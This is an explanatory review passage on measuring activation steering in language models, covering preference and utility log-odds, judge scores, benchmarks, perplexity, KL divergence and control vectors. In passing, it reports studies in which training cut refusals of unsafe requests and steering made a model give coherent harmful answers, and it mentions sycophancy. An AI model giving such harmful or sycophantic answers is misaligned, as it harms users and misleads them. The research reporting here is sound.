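They also worked out when competing wordings cannot change which of the top two answers ranks higher. If the probability left over for all other texts is smaller than the gap between those two answers, even giving all of it to the runner-up would not change their order. With "whirlpool bath" at 0.55 and "puddle" at 0.35, the leftover is 0.1 and the gap is 0.2, so the order cannot change. For instruction-tuned models given the choices and two examples, this condition held on at least 95 percent of questions. For a pair of full-length reviews, the leftover is practically 1, so the condition can never hold.

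A fuller alternative to the two-answer measure is to add up the probabilities of all texts that give the same answer. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls such a set an answer basin and its total probability the basin's mass. It estimates the mass by drawing many samples and counting how many fall into each basin. For reviews, this would require drawing samples at every steering strength and sorting them into praise, criticism and neither, work that the two-answer measure avoids.

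Averaging preference over prompts can be misleading, because the same steering vector can have opposite effects on different prompts. Yu and colleagues also built one to favour correct answers and added it to a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on questions about social bias and safety. The vector favoured whichever answer was already likelier, even when that answer was wrong. An average over all the questions could therefore show a sizeable increase in preference, or none, depending on how often the correct answer was already likelier.

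### Where does the lost probability go?

When measured utility falls, probability has moved from the two reference answers to other texts, which the formula doesn't identify. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show how much it can matter which texts these are. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that widens the gap between the log-probabilities of a wanted and an unwanted answer. That gap is the preference log-odds, so DPO trains directly for preference as measured here, although the "preference" in its name refers to the preferences of human raters. Razin and colleagues examined cases in which the gap grew while the wanted answer became less likely.

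In the simplest experiments, each model was trained on a single prompt with one-token answers. When Llama-3-8B was trained to favour "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. The tokens that gained probability included "yes" in lower case and "Yes" with a space before it, so the answer still meant yes. When OLMo-1B was trained to favour "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the tokens that gained most included "Yes".

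If we count only the favoured token, the utility log-odds fall from 4.6 to −3.5 in the first case and from 1.7 to −4.6 in the second. Both models can still respond to the question, although falls this large look like a collapse. The first model has changed its spelling, and the second its answer. Changes of answer also occur in realistic training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 74.4 percent of unsafe requests before DPO training meant to encourage refusals, and 33.4 percent afterwards.

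These experiments used training rather than a steering multiplier, so they don't show how often steering causes such shifts. They do show that two-answer utility can be low whether a model has harmlessly reworded its answers, reversed their meaning or produced gibberish. Reading a few samples is usually enough to tell which has happened.

### A fixed text hides mistakes that build up

When a model generates its own text, a bad token can lead to a worse one, and a repeated phrase makes further repetition more likely. This can't happen when the loss is computed, because the model predicts each token from the reference answer's earlier tokens rather than its own. A steered model may therefore assign a reasonable probability to a well-written review that it would be unable to finish.

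In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) found a related gap between answer formats. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward corrigibility and asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. The model chose to authorise the change when the two answers were listed as options, but when asked the same question without options, it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization".

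*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested steering toward three behaviours and found that the match between multiple-choice results and free writing depended on the behaviour. For sycophancy, the average score of the written answers rose as expected, from 1.35 with steering away from the behaviour to 2.29 with no steering and 2.77 with steering toward it. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. In 12 of 288 sets of matched answers, at least one answer was still unfinished at the limit of 4,096 tokens. Neither a choice between two options nor the loss on two finished texts can reveal this kind of failure.

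### Long answers tie utility to preference

The probability of a text shrinks with every token, so for answers of any length the sum $e^{-L_p}+e^{-L_n}$ is tiny and the denominator of the utility formula is almost exactly 1. What remains is

$$\text{utility log-odds} \approx \log\left(e^{-L_p}+e^{-L_n}\right) = -\min(L_p, L_n) + \log\left(1+e^{-|L_p-L_n|}\right)$$

The last term is always between 0 and 0.69, so utility is within 0.69 of the log-probability of the more likely answer.

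If both reviews are 50 tokens long, the total losses for the three settings in the table are 50 times the averages.

| Setting | Total $L_p$ | Total $L_n$ | Preference log-odds | Utility log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 80 | 60 | −20 | −60 |
| Moderate | 55 | 115 | 60 | −55 |
| Strong | 150 | 200 | 50 | −150 |

Moderate steering now raises utility by 5, whereas with average losses it lowered utility by 0.28. The two tables use the same model and texts and differ only in the convention. Steering changed the more likely answer from the unfavourable one, with a loss of 60, to the favourable one, with a loss of 55. Utility therefore rose because steering made praise more probable, which is what preference is supposed to measure.

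Xu and colleagues observe that utility rises slightly in some runs when m moves a little away from zero, and they suggest that the unsteered activation may not be in quite the best place for utility. That may be right, but the rise could also come from the likelier reference answer becoming a little more likely, with no gain in ability.

### Averaging the loss creates a different problem

Total losses favour short answers. If a model has an average loss of 1.5 per token on both a 20-token review and a 40-token review, the totals are 30 and 60, so the preference log-odds favour the short review by 30. Using the average loss per token removes this bias and keeps the numbers manageable.

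However, e raised to minus the average loss is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, not the probability of the text, and two such means can add up to more than 1. If both average losses are 0.5, each term is about 0.607 and the sum is about 1.21. The denominator is then about −0.21, so the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined. An average loss of 0.5 is not unusual for text that is easy to predict, so the formula fails when the model predicts well.

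The utility log-odds also rise steeply just before that point. They are 2.84 when both losses are 0.75 and 4.98 when both are 0.70. Lowering each loss by 0.05 per token thus adds more than 2 units, about as much as the collapse in the worked example removed. A few easy prompts near the limit could dominate an average over a whole test set.

One alternative is to treat each answer separately. *ORPO* (2024), which introduces a training method, computes the odds of a single answer as P/(1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. P is below 1 unless the model is certain of every token, so these odds are essentially always defined. For a loss of 0.5, the log-odds are 0.43. However, this method gives two separate scores and no shared utility. Another option would be to average the two terms instead of adding them, which keeps the total below 1 but abandons the derivation.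 Neither version gives the probability that a model does the task.

Total losses are safer, except when one answer is the beginning of another. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the answers' probabilities can then add up to more than 1. For example, every text that starts with "I would not" also starts with "I would", so the probability of "I would" already includes that of "I would not". Adding the end-of-text token to both answers fixes this.

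### What the measure is good for

Despite these problems, the measure has practical advantages over grading finished text. It requires no sampling or judge model, and it gives the same result every time. Each prompt takes two runs of the model at each strength, so trying fifty values of m takes little compute. By contrast, when about half of 100 sampled reviews are favourable, that share has a standard error of 5 percentage points even if the judge makes no mistakes. The main drawback is having to prepare the answer pairs, which many datasets lack. AxBench, a benchmark for steering toward concepts, had no matched pairs in its test set, so Xu and colleagues divided its 72 original examples per concept into 64 for training and 8 for testing.

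The measure also varies smoothly with m. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows why in a simplified model, where steering multiplies the probability of each token z by $e^{m M(z)}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. M(z) measures how much more likely the token is after prompts that show the concept than after prompts that don't. The log-odds between two tokens therefore change linearly with m. Generated text, by contrast, can stay the same over a range of strengths and then change abruptly, because a small change in probability affects the text only when it changes which token the model picks.

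Pres and colleagues give an example of a large shift that the generated text did not show. They steered a model toward short-sighted choices and offered it a new car now or a better one in a year. The model still wrote that it would prefer the "latter" option. But "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so a different random draw could have produced the short-sighted answer. Without steering, "latter" had a probability of 0.307 and "immediate" was not among the ten most likely tokens, so its probability was about 0.004 or less. Steering therefore moved the log-odds between the two words by more than 4.

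Pres and colleagues scored steering by the probabilities of 50 pairs of written answers, much as Xu and colleagues did, but reported the changes for the two answers separately. On a rescaled measure, one method for steering toward truthfulness raised the scores of the least probable of the truthful answers by 0.08 and lowered those of the most probable of the untruthful answers by 0.08. Steering toward short-sightedness lowered the far-sighted answers by 0.05, but also lowered the short-sighted answers by 0.02. The gap between desired and undesired answers moved in the intended direction in both cases, but only the truthfulness method made the desired answers more likely. GPT-4 wrote the answers, so they may not resemble what Llama 2 would write, though Pres and colleagues consider this less serious when comparing the steered and unsteered model. Publishing $L_p$ and $L_n$ alongside the two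 log-odds would preserve the separate changes and let readers check whether a change in utility depends on using totals or averages.

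## How is damage to general output quality measured?

Xu and colleagues' measure of utility requires two matched answers to every prompt, which most steering studies don't have. Researchers instead grade the output with a judge model, test the steered model on a benchmark, or compute a statistic from its probabilities.

### Judged fluency and relevance

A widely used scoring rule comes from AxBench. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, have OpenAI's GPT-4o mini give each steered answer three grades of 0, 1 or 2: c for the presence of the concept, i for relevance to the instruction and f for fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is 0 if any grade is 0:

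$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with grades (2, 2, 0) therefore scores 0, and one with grades (2, 1, 1) scores 1.2. The arithmetic mean would be 1.33 for both, so unreadable text that mentions the right things would score the same as a passable answer.

Wu and colleagues also tried using one prompt to get a single overall rating from the judge, but the rating usually didn't reflect a missing concept as long as the answer followed the instruction. They grade fluency separately because a model can otherwise score well with fragments that relate to both the concept and the instruction.

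The grades are narrower than their names suggest. The relevance prompt has the judge check only whether the answer is on topic, and the fluency prompt has it ignore completeness and relevance. A well-written answer could score 2 on all three grades even if every fact in it is wrong.

Judge models also make mistakes. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) had three people label 1,368 answers, partly for how each answer treated a disputed fact, and they almost always agreed. A judge model reached a macro-F1 of 0.56 out of 1, below the 0.80 the researchers had required in advance. The raters found all but one of the answers coherent, so the result casts doubt on judge models' assessments of content more than of readability.

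### One score or a curve

AxBench tries 14 strengths for each concept on ten instructions. It picks the strength with the best overall score on five of the instructions and reports that strength's score on the other five. This is fair to methods that need different strengths, and it gives a simple ranking, with prompting first. But reducing each method to one number hides differences in quality. Grades of (1, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 1) both give 1.5, although the first answer is well written but barely expresses the concept, and the second expresses it fully but is awkwardly written. The number also doesn't show how quickly quality falls if the strength is raised a little further.

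A curve of concept against quality shows how much room there is to adjust the steering strength, which a single best score would not reveal. *Steerable by Design* (2026) reports such a curve for difference of means on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, measuring quality as the harmonic mean of fluency and relevance. When the strength m went from 0.2 to 0.4, the concept grade rose from 0.50 to 0.82 and quality fell from 1.01 to 0.25, which leaves hardly any room for adjustment. At m = 4, quality was 0.04 and the concept grade was still rising, because the judge detected the concept in text that was no longer coherent. The paper's own method, which relies on a specially pretrained model, raised the concept grade from 0.37 to 1.31 over part of its range while quality fell only from 1.30 to 1.19.

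Reporting even two scores is more informative than reporting one. In a test on ten concepts, *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) reports an average concept grade of 0.78 for its steering method and an overall score of 0.20, with the best strength chosen separately for each measure. The method could evidently produce the concepts, but seldom in a usable answer.

Which of two methods is better can also depend on how much quality the user requires. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the proposed method reached concept grades that no other method reached at any level of fluency. But Linear-AcT, one of the other methods, did better on all three models in a narrow range at the high-fluency end.

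A common compromise is to set a minimum quality score and report how strongly a method can express the concept while meeting it. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, choose the setting that expresses a trait most strongly while keeping average coherence at 75 out of 100 or higher. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) searches for the steering strengths that give coherence scores just above and below 80, then interpolates between them. The minimum is somewhat arbitrary, and averages can hide failures. An average of 75 could mean that every answer is slightly awkward, or that three quarters are perfect and the rest are gibberish.

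### Weak steering and broken text can look the same

The harmonic mean gives 0 both to a good answer that lacks the concept (0, 2, 2) and to an unreadable answer that contains it (2, 2, 0). Any count of answers that are both on target and readable has the same ambiguity.

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B, an open Alibaba model. They fine-tuned a copy on insecure code, which can make a model behave harmfully in areas unrelated to programming. Their steering vectors were the average differences between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models on the same prompts. They added these vectors to layers 0 to 15 of the original model and gave it 313 harmful requests. The target behaviour was a harmful answer that a judge also rated above 50 out of 100 for coherence.

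| Strength m | Coherent answers (of 313) | Average coherence | Coherent and harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 94.05 | 1 |
| 3 | 63 | 26.43 | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.30 | 0 |

The number of coherent and harmful answers was 27 at strength m = 2 and peaked at 117 at m = 2.5. At strength 1 the steering was too weak to have much effect, and at strength 5 the model could barely write. One of its answers began with end-of-text markers. The last column alone would therefore make the model look about equally safe at strengths 1 and 5.

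The fall in harmful answers from 117 to 40 also reflects broken text. At strength 3, 40 of the 63 coherent answers were harmful, or 63 percent, compared with 1 of 313 at strength 1. However, the requests that still got coherent answers at strength 3 may not be typical of the rest. Reporting the number of coherent answers alongside the number of harmful ones lets readers see how both changed.

### Benchmarks

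Benchmarks replace the judge's opinion with questions that have known answers. The usual choice is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses eleven measures, including MMLU, easy mathematics problems and IFEval, in which a program checks whether the answer follows explicit instructions. It rescales the change in each measure and averages all eleven. Improvements count as negative damage, so a gain on one test can hide a loss on another.

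Accuracy can hide damage even within a single test, because it reflects only the net of gains and losses. *CorrSteer* (2025) used steering to improve the MMLU results of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and compared it with fine-tuning. Steering corrected 697 wrong answers and made 182 correct answers wrong, for a net gain of 515. Fine-tuning corrected 1,616 and made 1,108 wrong, for a net gain of 508. The net gains are nearly equal, but fine-tuning made about six times as many correct answers wrong.

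A model's accuracy can collapse even if it hasn't lost knowledge. In *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026), the MMLU results of rival methods collapsed when steering acted on every token, because the models wrote strings that looked like web addresses. A scorer that only compares the probabilities of the answer letters can miss damage, because it doesn't test whether the model can still write. *CorrSteer* found fewer side effects on tasks with one-token answers than on tasks with longer answers, where the effects of steering build up.

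In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) pick the steering strength that gives each method the most control on held-out data, then measure the method's accuracy on four general benchmarks at that strength. They set separate pass marks for control and accuracy, so strong control can't compensate for lost ability. However, a method that fails at this strength might have passed at a slightly lower one, and a test at one strength can't show this.

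### Loss on ordinary text

Researchers can also check for damage by measuring how well the steered model predicts human-written text, such as web pages or Wikipedia articles. The average loss per token is the cross-entropy, and e raised to that number is the perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is sensitive to damage. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) steered a model away from fabrication with two kinds of vector, one from activations at the end of the prompt and one from activations during the response. At strength 0.5, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 5.23 with the first and 7.99 with the second. At strength 1.5, the figures were 13.85 and 276. The second vector was also less effective at reducing fabrication.

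In the simplified model of *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, steering always raises cross-entropy on the training text. When the steering strength m is small, the increase is proportional to m².

Part of that loss may be what the user wanted. A model steered toward weddings should assign a lower probability to a page about tax law. *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (2025) steered a small Gemma model with a direction related to French and measured the change in loss on a random sample of texts. The loss fell most on a French text and rose most on a Dutch one. An average over the whole sample combines the intended effect with the damage. Like the loss on an answer pair, cross-entropy doesn't measure mistakes that build up as the model writes.

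### Perplexity of the model's own output

Researchers also use a second, unsteered model to measure the perplexity of the steered model's text, as Turner and colleagues did for their disfluency score. However, repetitive text can score well on this measure because it is easy to predict. If a model writes "good good good" and the scoring model gives each further "good" a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the repeated words is 1/0.9, or about 1.1, far lower than that of normal prose.

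*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found that ranking outputs by perplexity can place broken text above sound text. Among the continuations it examined, one made up of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed short sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unusual place had the highest.

The distinct-2 score detects repetition. It is the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences. "Very good very good very good" contains five pairs but only two different ones, so it scores 0.4. When *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) steered models that were writing summaries, distinct-2 changed more than the other text-quality measures at moderate steering strengths. But distinct-2 cannot detect incoherent text that doesn't repeat word pairs. "Food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##" gets a perfect score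 of 1, whereas its perplexity would be very high, so using both measures works better than using either alone.

### KL divergence from the unsteered model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the steered model's predictions with the original model's. If p is the original distribution over next tokens and q the steered one,

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence is 0 when the original and steered models give every token the same probability. If the original model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and steering changes these to 0.9 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.51. Computing it requires no judge or correct answers, and it can detect changes too small to alter the generated text.

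Researchers use off-target KL to measure changes other than the intended effect, but the name covers two different quantities. Luo and colleagues compute it on neutral prompts, over 16 tokens. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computes it on the steered prompt, after removing the tokens that express the concept and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. For example, suppose the concept is the third-person verb ending, and the model gives "run" 0.4, "runs" 0.2, "dog" 0.3 and "the" 0.1. If steering only swaps the probabilities of "run" and "runs", the total KL is 0.14 and the off-target KL is 0. This method works well for verb endings, because it is clear which tokens belong to the concept. It would be much harder to apply to a trait such as cheerfulness, which can affect almost any word.

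Off-target KL measures change, which isn't always damage. The model that Razin and colleagues trained to write "yes" in place of "Yes" would have a large KL, but its answers would be as good as before.

### Control directions

Even a perfect measure of quality cannot distinguish the effect of the concept from the disturbance that any large enough vector causes. The standard control is therefore a random vector of the same length.

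Vectors of equal length can disturb a model very unequally. For a small added vector δ, Wang, Zhao and colleagues show that

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta$$

where the matrix G describes how sensitive the output is to movement in each direction. In GPT-2 Small, the sensitivities along G's main directions differed by a factor of more than a million. A random vector spreads its length over all directions, and most of them barely matter. The deception experiment fits this picture, because random vectors left perplexity near its normal level while real ones of the same strength could ruin it. A steering vector that outperforms such a feeble control may simply have disturbed the model more.

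There are two ways to make the comparison fairer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues adjust each method until the concept reaches a set probability, such as 0.7, and then compare off-target KL. Luo and colleagues instead scale every vector until its off-target KL is between 0.09 and 0.11 and then compare the change in behaviour.

In their main test, they steered Qwen3-14B against sycophancy with a difference-of-means vector, which moved the gap between the logits of two answers by 4.23. They compared this vector with 320 vectors of each of three kinds: random vectors, random vectors confined to the eight directions in which activations vary most, and vectors made from shuffled labels. They made the last kind by randomly swapping which answer in each pair counted as sycophantic, then averaging the differences as before.

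| Control, matched on off-target KL | Effect that 95% of vectors stayed below | Vectors that beat the real one | Vectors with a cosine of at least 0.5 to the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Random, eight main directions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The random vectors had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5 percent of the real vector's, so about a quarter of the change required no information about sycophancy. Disturbance alone can't explain the rest, because reversing the real vector moved the gap by −3.90.

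Shuffling the labels may not remove the concept from a steering vector, even though it looks like the strictest control. Suppose four pairs all have the difference (0, 1), and shuffling reverses one of them. The average is then (0, 0.5), which rescales to the original vector. Using more pairs doesn't solve this, because the effect depends on how much of each pair's difference lies along the shared direction. In Luo and colleagues' test, the real vector narrowly failed to beat the shuffled ones at the significance level they had set in advance. But all four shuffled vectors that beat it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they were nearly the same vector. Luo and colleagues let the negative verdict stand and recommend publishing the cosines with it.

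Matching vectors on KL equalises only the average change on one set of neutral prompts over a few tokens, so two vectors with the same KL could still do different amounts of damage in a long answer. The comparison also covers only one behaviour at one layer of one model.

A single random vector is a poor control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) tested one while steering stories toward or away from events labelled "social". At the two highest strengths, the random vector lowered the measured rate by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points. The rates with the real vectors still differed from those with the random vector by 18 to 34 points in the intended directions.

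Another possible control is a vector built the same way for a different target. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) compares each framework's vector with its rival's. If both make answers more moralising in general, that shared effect cancels out, whereas in a comparison with a random vector it would look like an effect of the chosen framework. Cao and colleagues built a similar control from a model fine-tuned on secure code. At strength 3, in layers 22 to 25, this vector left all 313 answers coherent and produced no harmful ones, while the insecure-code vector produced coherent harmful answers to 23 percent of the requests. Because the secure-code answers were all coherent, the absence of harmful ones cannot be a side effect of broken text. But Cao and colleagues did not rescale the secure-code vector, so it may have steered the model less strongly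 at the same m.

None of these controls rules out the possibility that a vector just favours one answer. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends applying the vector to tasks that the model already gets at least 95 percent right, where pushing every answer toward one label would lower the score, and comparing the vector's effect with that of directly raising that label's logit. Luo and colleagues ran a related check on two models, scoring the answers in two ways. In all four cases, their vector improved the score on questions where the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered the score where the user was right, which suggests that the models had become more likely to contradict users whether or not they were right.

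## What happens to preference and utility as steering gets stronger?

As the steering strength m grows from zero, preference for the target concept first rises in a nearly straight line, then bends and flattens. Utility is highest near m = 0, falls as m moves away from zero in either direction, and eventually levels off. Xu and colleagues found these shapes with steering vectors, LoRA and local fine-tuning.

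### The measured curves

Xu and colleagues steered one layer in each of two models, layer 20 in Gemma and layer 14 in Qwen, using three datasets. One contains questions about whether the model would make statements typical of a psychopath, one contains open-ended questions about seeking power, and one covers ten concepts from AxBench. They trained each kind of intervention in two ways, once by ordinary fine-tuning and once with RePS, a training objective that compares wanted and unwanted answers. A seventh version used a difference of means, which needs no training. For each version, they varied m across positive and negative values and computed the two log-odds from answer pairs.

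For small m, the preference log-odds grow roughly in proportion to m. After a transition, they level off. Utility stays close to its maximum only in a narrow range of m around zero. The curves for the three methods have similar shapes, but we can't use them to determine which method's curve bends first, because values of m aren't comparable across methods.

The preference curve, measured in log-odds, flattens when stronger steering stops widening the gap between the losses on the two answers. Log-odds, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit, so the plateau needs an explanation other than a ceiling effect.

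Other ways of finding a steering direction give similar results. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) takes its directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many separate features, and steers toward seven types of question. As steering got stronger, the match with the requested type improved in all seven cases, but fluency and format scores fell at large strengths. In five cases, the match initially improved with little loss of fluency.

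The usable range can end abruptly. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 60 messages that called for acknowledgement and no advice. Without steering, the model acknowledged 65 percent of them without giving advice. This rose to 82 percent when the added vector was half as long as the average activation at the steered layer, and to 98 percent when it was equally long. At 1.5 times the average length, the replies failed a simple check for length and repetition.

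### Steering as a change of prior

Bigelow and colleagues compared steering with another way of changing a model's behaviour, which is to put examples in the prompt. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would make a given statement, after showing it between 0 and 128 similar questions with the answers that a certain persona would give. The personas included a psychopath, a narcissist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. At the same time they steered the model toward the persona with a difference of means. If p is the probability of the answer that fits the persona and N is the number of examples, their formula is

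$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + c\,N^{k}$$

The constant b is the log-odds with no steering and no examples, a measures how strongly the vector acts, and c and k describe the effect of the examples. Since k is less than 1, each further example adds less than the one before.

The formula has the same structure as Bayes' rule in log-odds, which adds the strength of the evidence to a prior, the belief held before seeing the evidence. Bigelow and colleagues interpret the examples as evidence for the persona. They interpret steering as a change to the prior because it adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains.

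Suppose b = −4, a = 2, c = 0.5 and k = 0.5. An unsteered model then needs 64 examples to have a 50% chance of answering in character, because 0.5 × √64 = 4. With m = 1, it needs 16. Small changes near that point have large effects. With 16 examples, raising m from 0 to 1 increases p from 0.12 to 0.50, and raising it to 2 increases p to 0.88.

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to the results at most of the steering strengths and used it to predict the rest. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured results across the five personas. The formula also predicted how many examples the model would need to reach even odds, with a correlation of 0.97. The predictions were about as good for Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, but weaker for traits the model already favoured, such as an interest in science (0.87). Steering had no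 clear effect on one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

The figure of 0.98 is high, but the formula predicts averages over 100 random sets of examples, not individual answers. These averages run from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and most S-shaped curves would correlate well with such data. Averages can also hide cases where steering fails. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares seven ways of prompting for the vector and finds that all of them worked on average, yet often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs.

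The Bayesian reading also goes somewhat beyond the data. The experiment shows that the effects of steering and examples add in log-odds. A fixed piece of evidence, such as an extra sentence in every prompt, would also add a constant, so the results don't show that steering changes the prior rather than adding evidence.

The formula also applies only to a limited range of steering strengths. Bigelow and colleagues tried 33 strengths between −10 and 10 but fitted the formula to 29 of them, and they limited their main analysis to strengths where behaviour still changed steadily. That range extended to m = 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, but only to m = 1.5 for the two nihilistic personas. At higher strengths, the probability of an in-character answer drifted to 0.5, even when the prompt contained many examples.

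Because the starting point b varies, so does the strength needed for a given result. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026) steers models toward long-term thinking and looks for the strength at which the long-term answer reaches probability 0.5. In one condition, Gemma 2 2B gave that answer with probability 0.93 without steering, so no positive strength qualified. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) finds that the response is not proportional to strength and recommends comparing the strengths that produce equal effects. Comparing effects at equal strength becomes uninformative once one of them is near its ceiling.

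### Why some words rise and then fall

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau derive curves of this kind from a simplified model. They assume the model is perfectly trained, so its predicted probabilities equal the frequencies in the training data. A concept is a set of tokens, and every context belongs to a single concept. A token is more likely after a context from its own concept than after a context from another concept. The model stores one activation for each context and turns it into logits with a single matrix.

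Under these assumptions, a token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that softmax cancels. The steering vector is the average activation over q contexts that show the concept (the set P) minus the average over q contrasting contexts (the set N). Since the matrix is linear, adding m times this vector adds mM(z) to the logit of token z, where

$$M(z) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \in P}\log p(z \mid c_i) - \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \in N}\log p(z \mid c_i)$$

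(They call M the token's log-odds, although it compares the same token's probability in two kinds of context.) Applying softmax gives the steered probabilities:

$$p_m(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{mM(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{mM(z')}}$$

Suppose a model steered toward praise has written "The food was", and only three words can follow. "Superb" has a probability of 0.1 and M = 2, "good" has a probability of 0.3 and M = 1, and the neutral word "served" has a probability of 0.6 and M = 0.

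| m | "superb" | "good" | "served" | Log-odds of praise | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.41 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 2.55 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 6.26 | 3.75 |

"Good" is a word of praise, and yet stronger steering eventually makes it less likely. The derivative shows why:

$$\frac{d\,p_m(z)}{dm} = p_m(z)\,\big(M(z) - \bar M_m\big)$$

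Here $\bar M_m$ is the average of M under the steered probabilities. A word gains probability as long as its M is above this average. Steering moves probability toward words with a high M, so the average rises, from 0.5 at m = 0 to 1.06 at m = 1. At m ≈ 0.9 it passes 1, the M of "good", and from then on "good" loses probability to "superb". Only the words with the highest M gain probability at every strength, and only those with the lowest M always lose it.

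In the simplified model, concept words have a positive M and all other words have an M of zero or less. The probabilities of unrelated words therefore peak at a lower steering strength than those of concept words. This leaves a range of strengths in which unrelated words are already becoming less likely but the language model can still choose among several concept words. Since $\bar M_m$ depends on the original probabilities, this range varies by prompt, and no single strength m is best for all prompts.

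### From words to the whole concept

To get the probability F of the concept as a whole, we add up the probabilities of its words. In log-odds the result is simple:

$$\frac{d}{dm}\log\frac{F}{1-F} = \bar M_{\text{concept}} - \bar M_{\text{rest}}$$

The two terms on the right are the averages of M among the concept's words and among all the others. The first is always larger, so stronger steering makes the concept more likely. If the difference were constant, the log-odds would follow a straight line and F an S-shaped logistic curve, as Bigelow and colleagues found. In practice the difference changes a little, which bends the line. In the example it starts at 1.25 and approaches 2, so the log-odds of praise rise by 1.36 over the first unit of m and by 1.60 over the second.

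The simplified model thus explains the straight part of the preference curve without reference to beliefs. It does not explain the plateau, because in this model the log-odds keep rising without limit as steering gets stronger.

### What the shift costs

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure the cost by the cross-entropy on the training data. For a single context, the increase caused by steering is

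$$\Delta\text{CE}(m) = \log\sum_z p(z)\,e^{mM(z)} - m\sum_z p(z)\,M(z)$$

The slope of this curve equals the average of M with steering minus the average without it. At m = 0 the two averages are equal, so the slope is zero. As m grows, the slope increases at a rate equal to the variance of M. Close to zero the curve is therefore a parabola:

$$\Delta\text{CE}(m) \approx \frac{m^2}{2}\,\text{Var}(M)$$

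Averaging this over all contexts gives the theorem. In the example the variance is 0.45, so the loss of utility is about 0.225m², or 0.002 at m = 0.1. Steering a tenth as strongly loses about a hundredth as much utility, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that utility stays near its maximum in a narrow range around zero.

We can also use the variance to identify which vectors reduce utility most. A vector that strongly raises the logits of some common words and lowers those of others reduces utility a lot, even at modest strengths. Changing every logit by the same amount would not affect the model's output, so it would not reduce utility.

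Xu and colleagues attribute the loss of utility to activations leaving the valid region, the part of activation space that the rest of the model can turn into sound text. The simplified model has no such region, because its matrix decodes every activation equally well. Steering still worsens its predictions, because it moves probability away from the words that come next. A loss of utility alone therefore doesn't show that activations have left a valid region.

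### When the prompt stops mattering

The simplified model leaves out normalisation. Before a real transformer computes its logits, it divides the final activation by its length (and multiplies each entry by a learned constant), so that only the direction counts. With steering at one layer, the activation that enters this step is

$$h + m\,v + R(m)$$

where h is the unsteered activation at the steered layer, v is the steering vector and R(m) is everything the later layers add. Those layers normalise their own inputs, so R(m) can't grow beyond a fixed size, however large m becomes. The term mv can, and eventually it swamps the other two.

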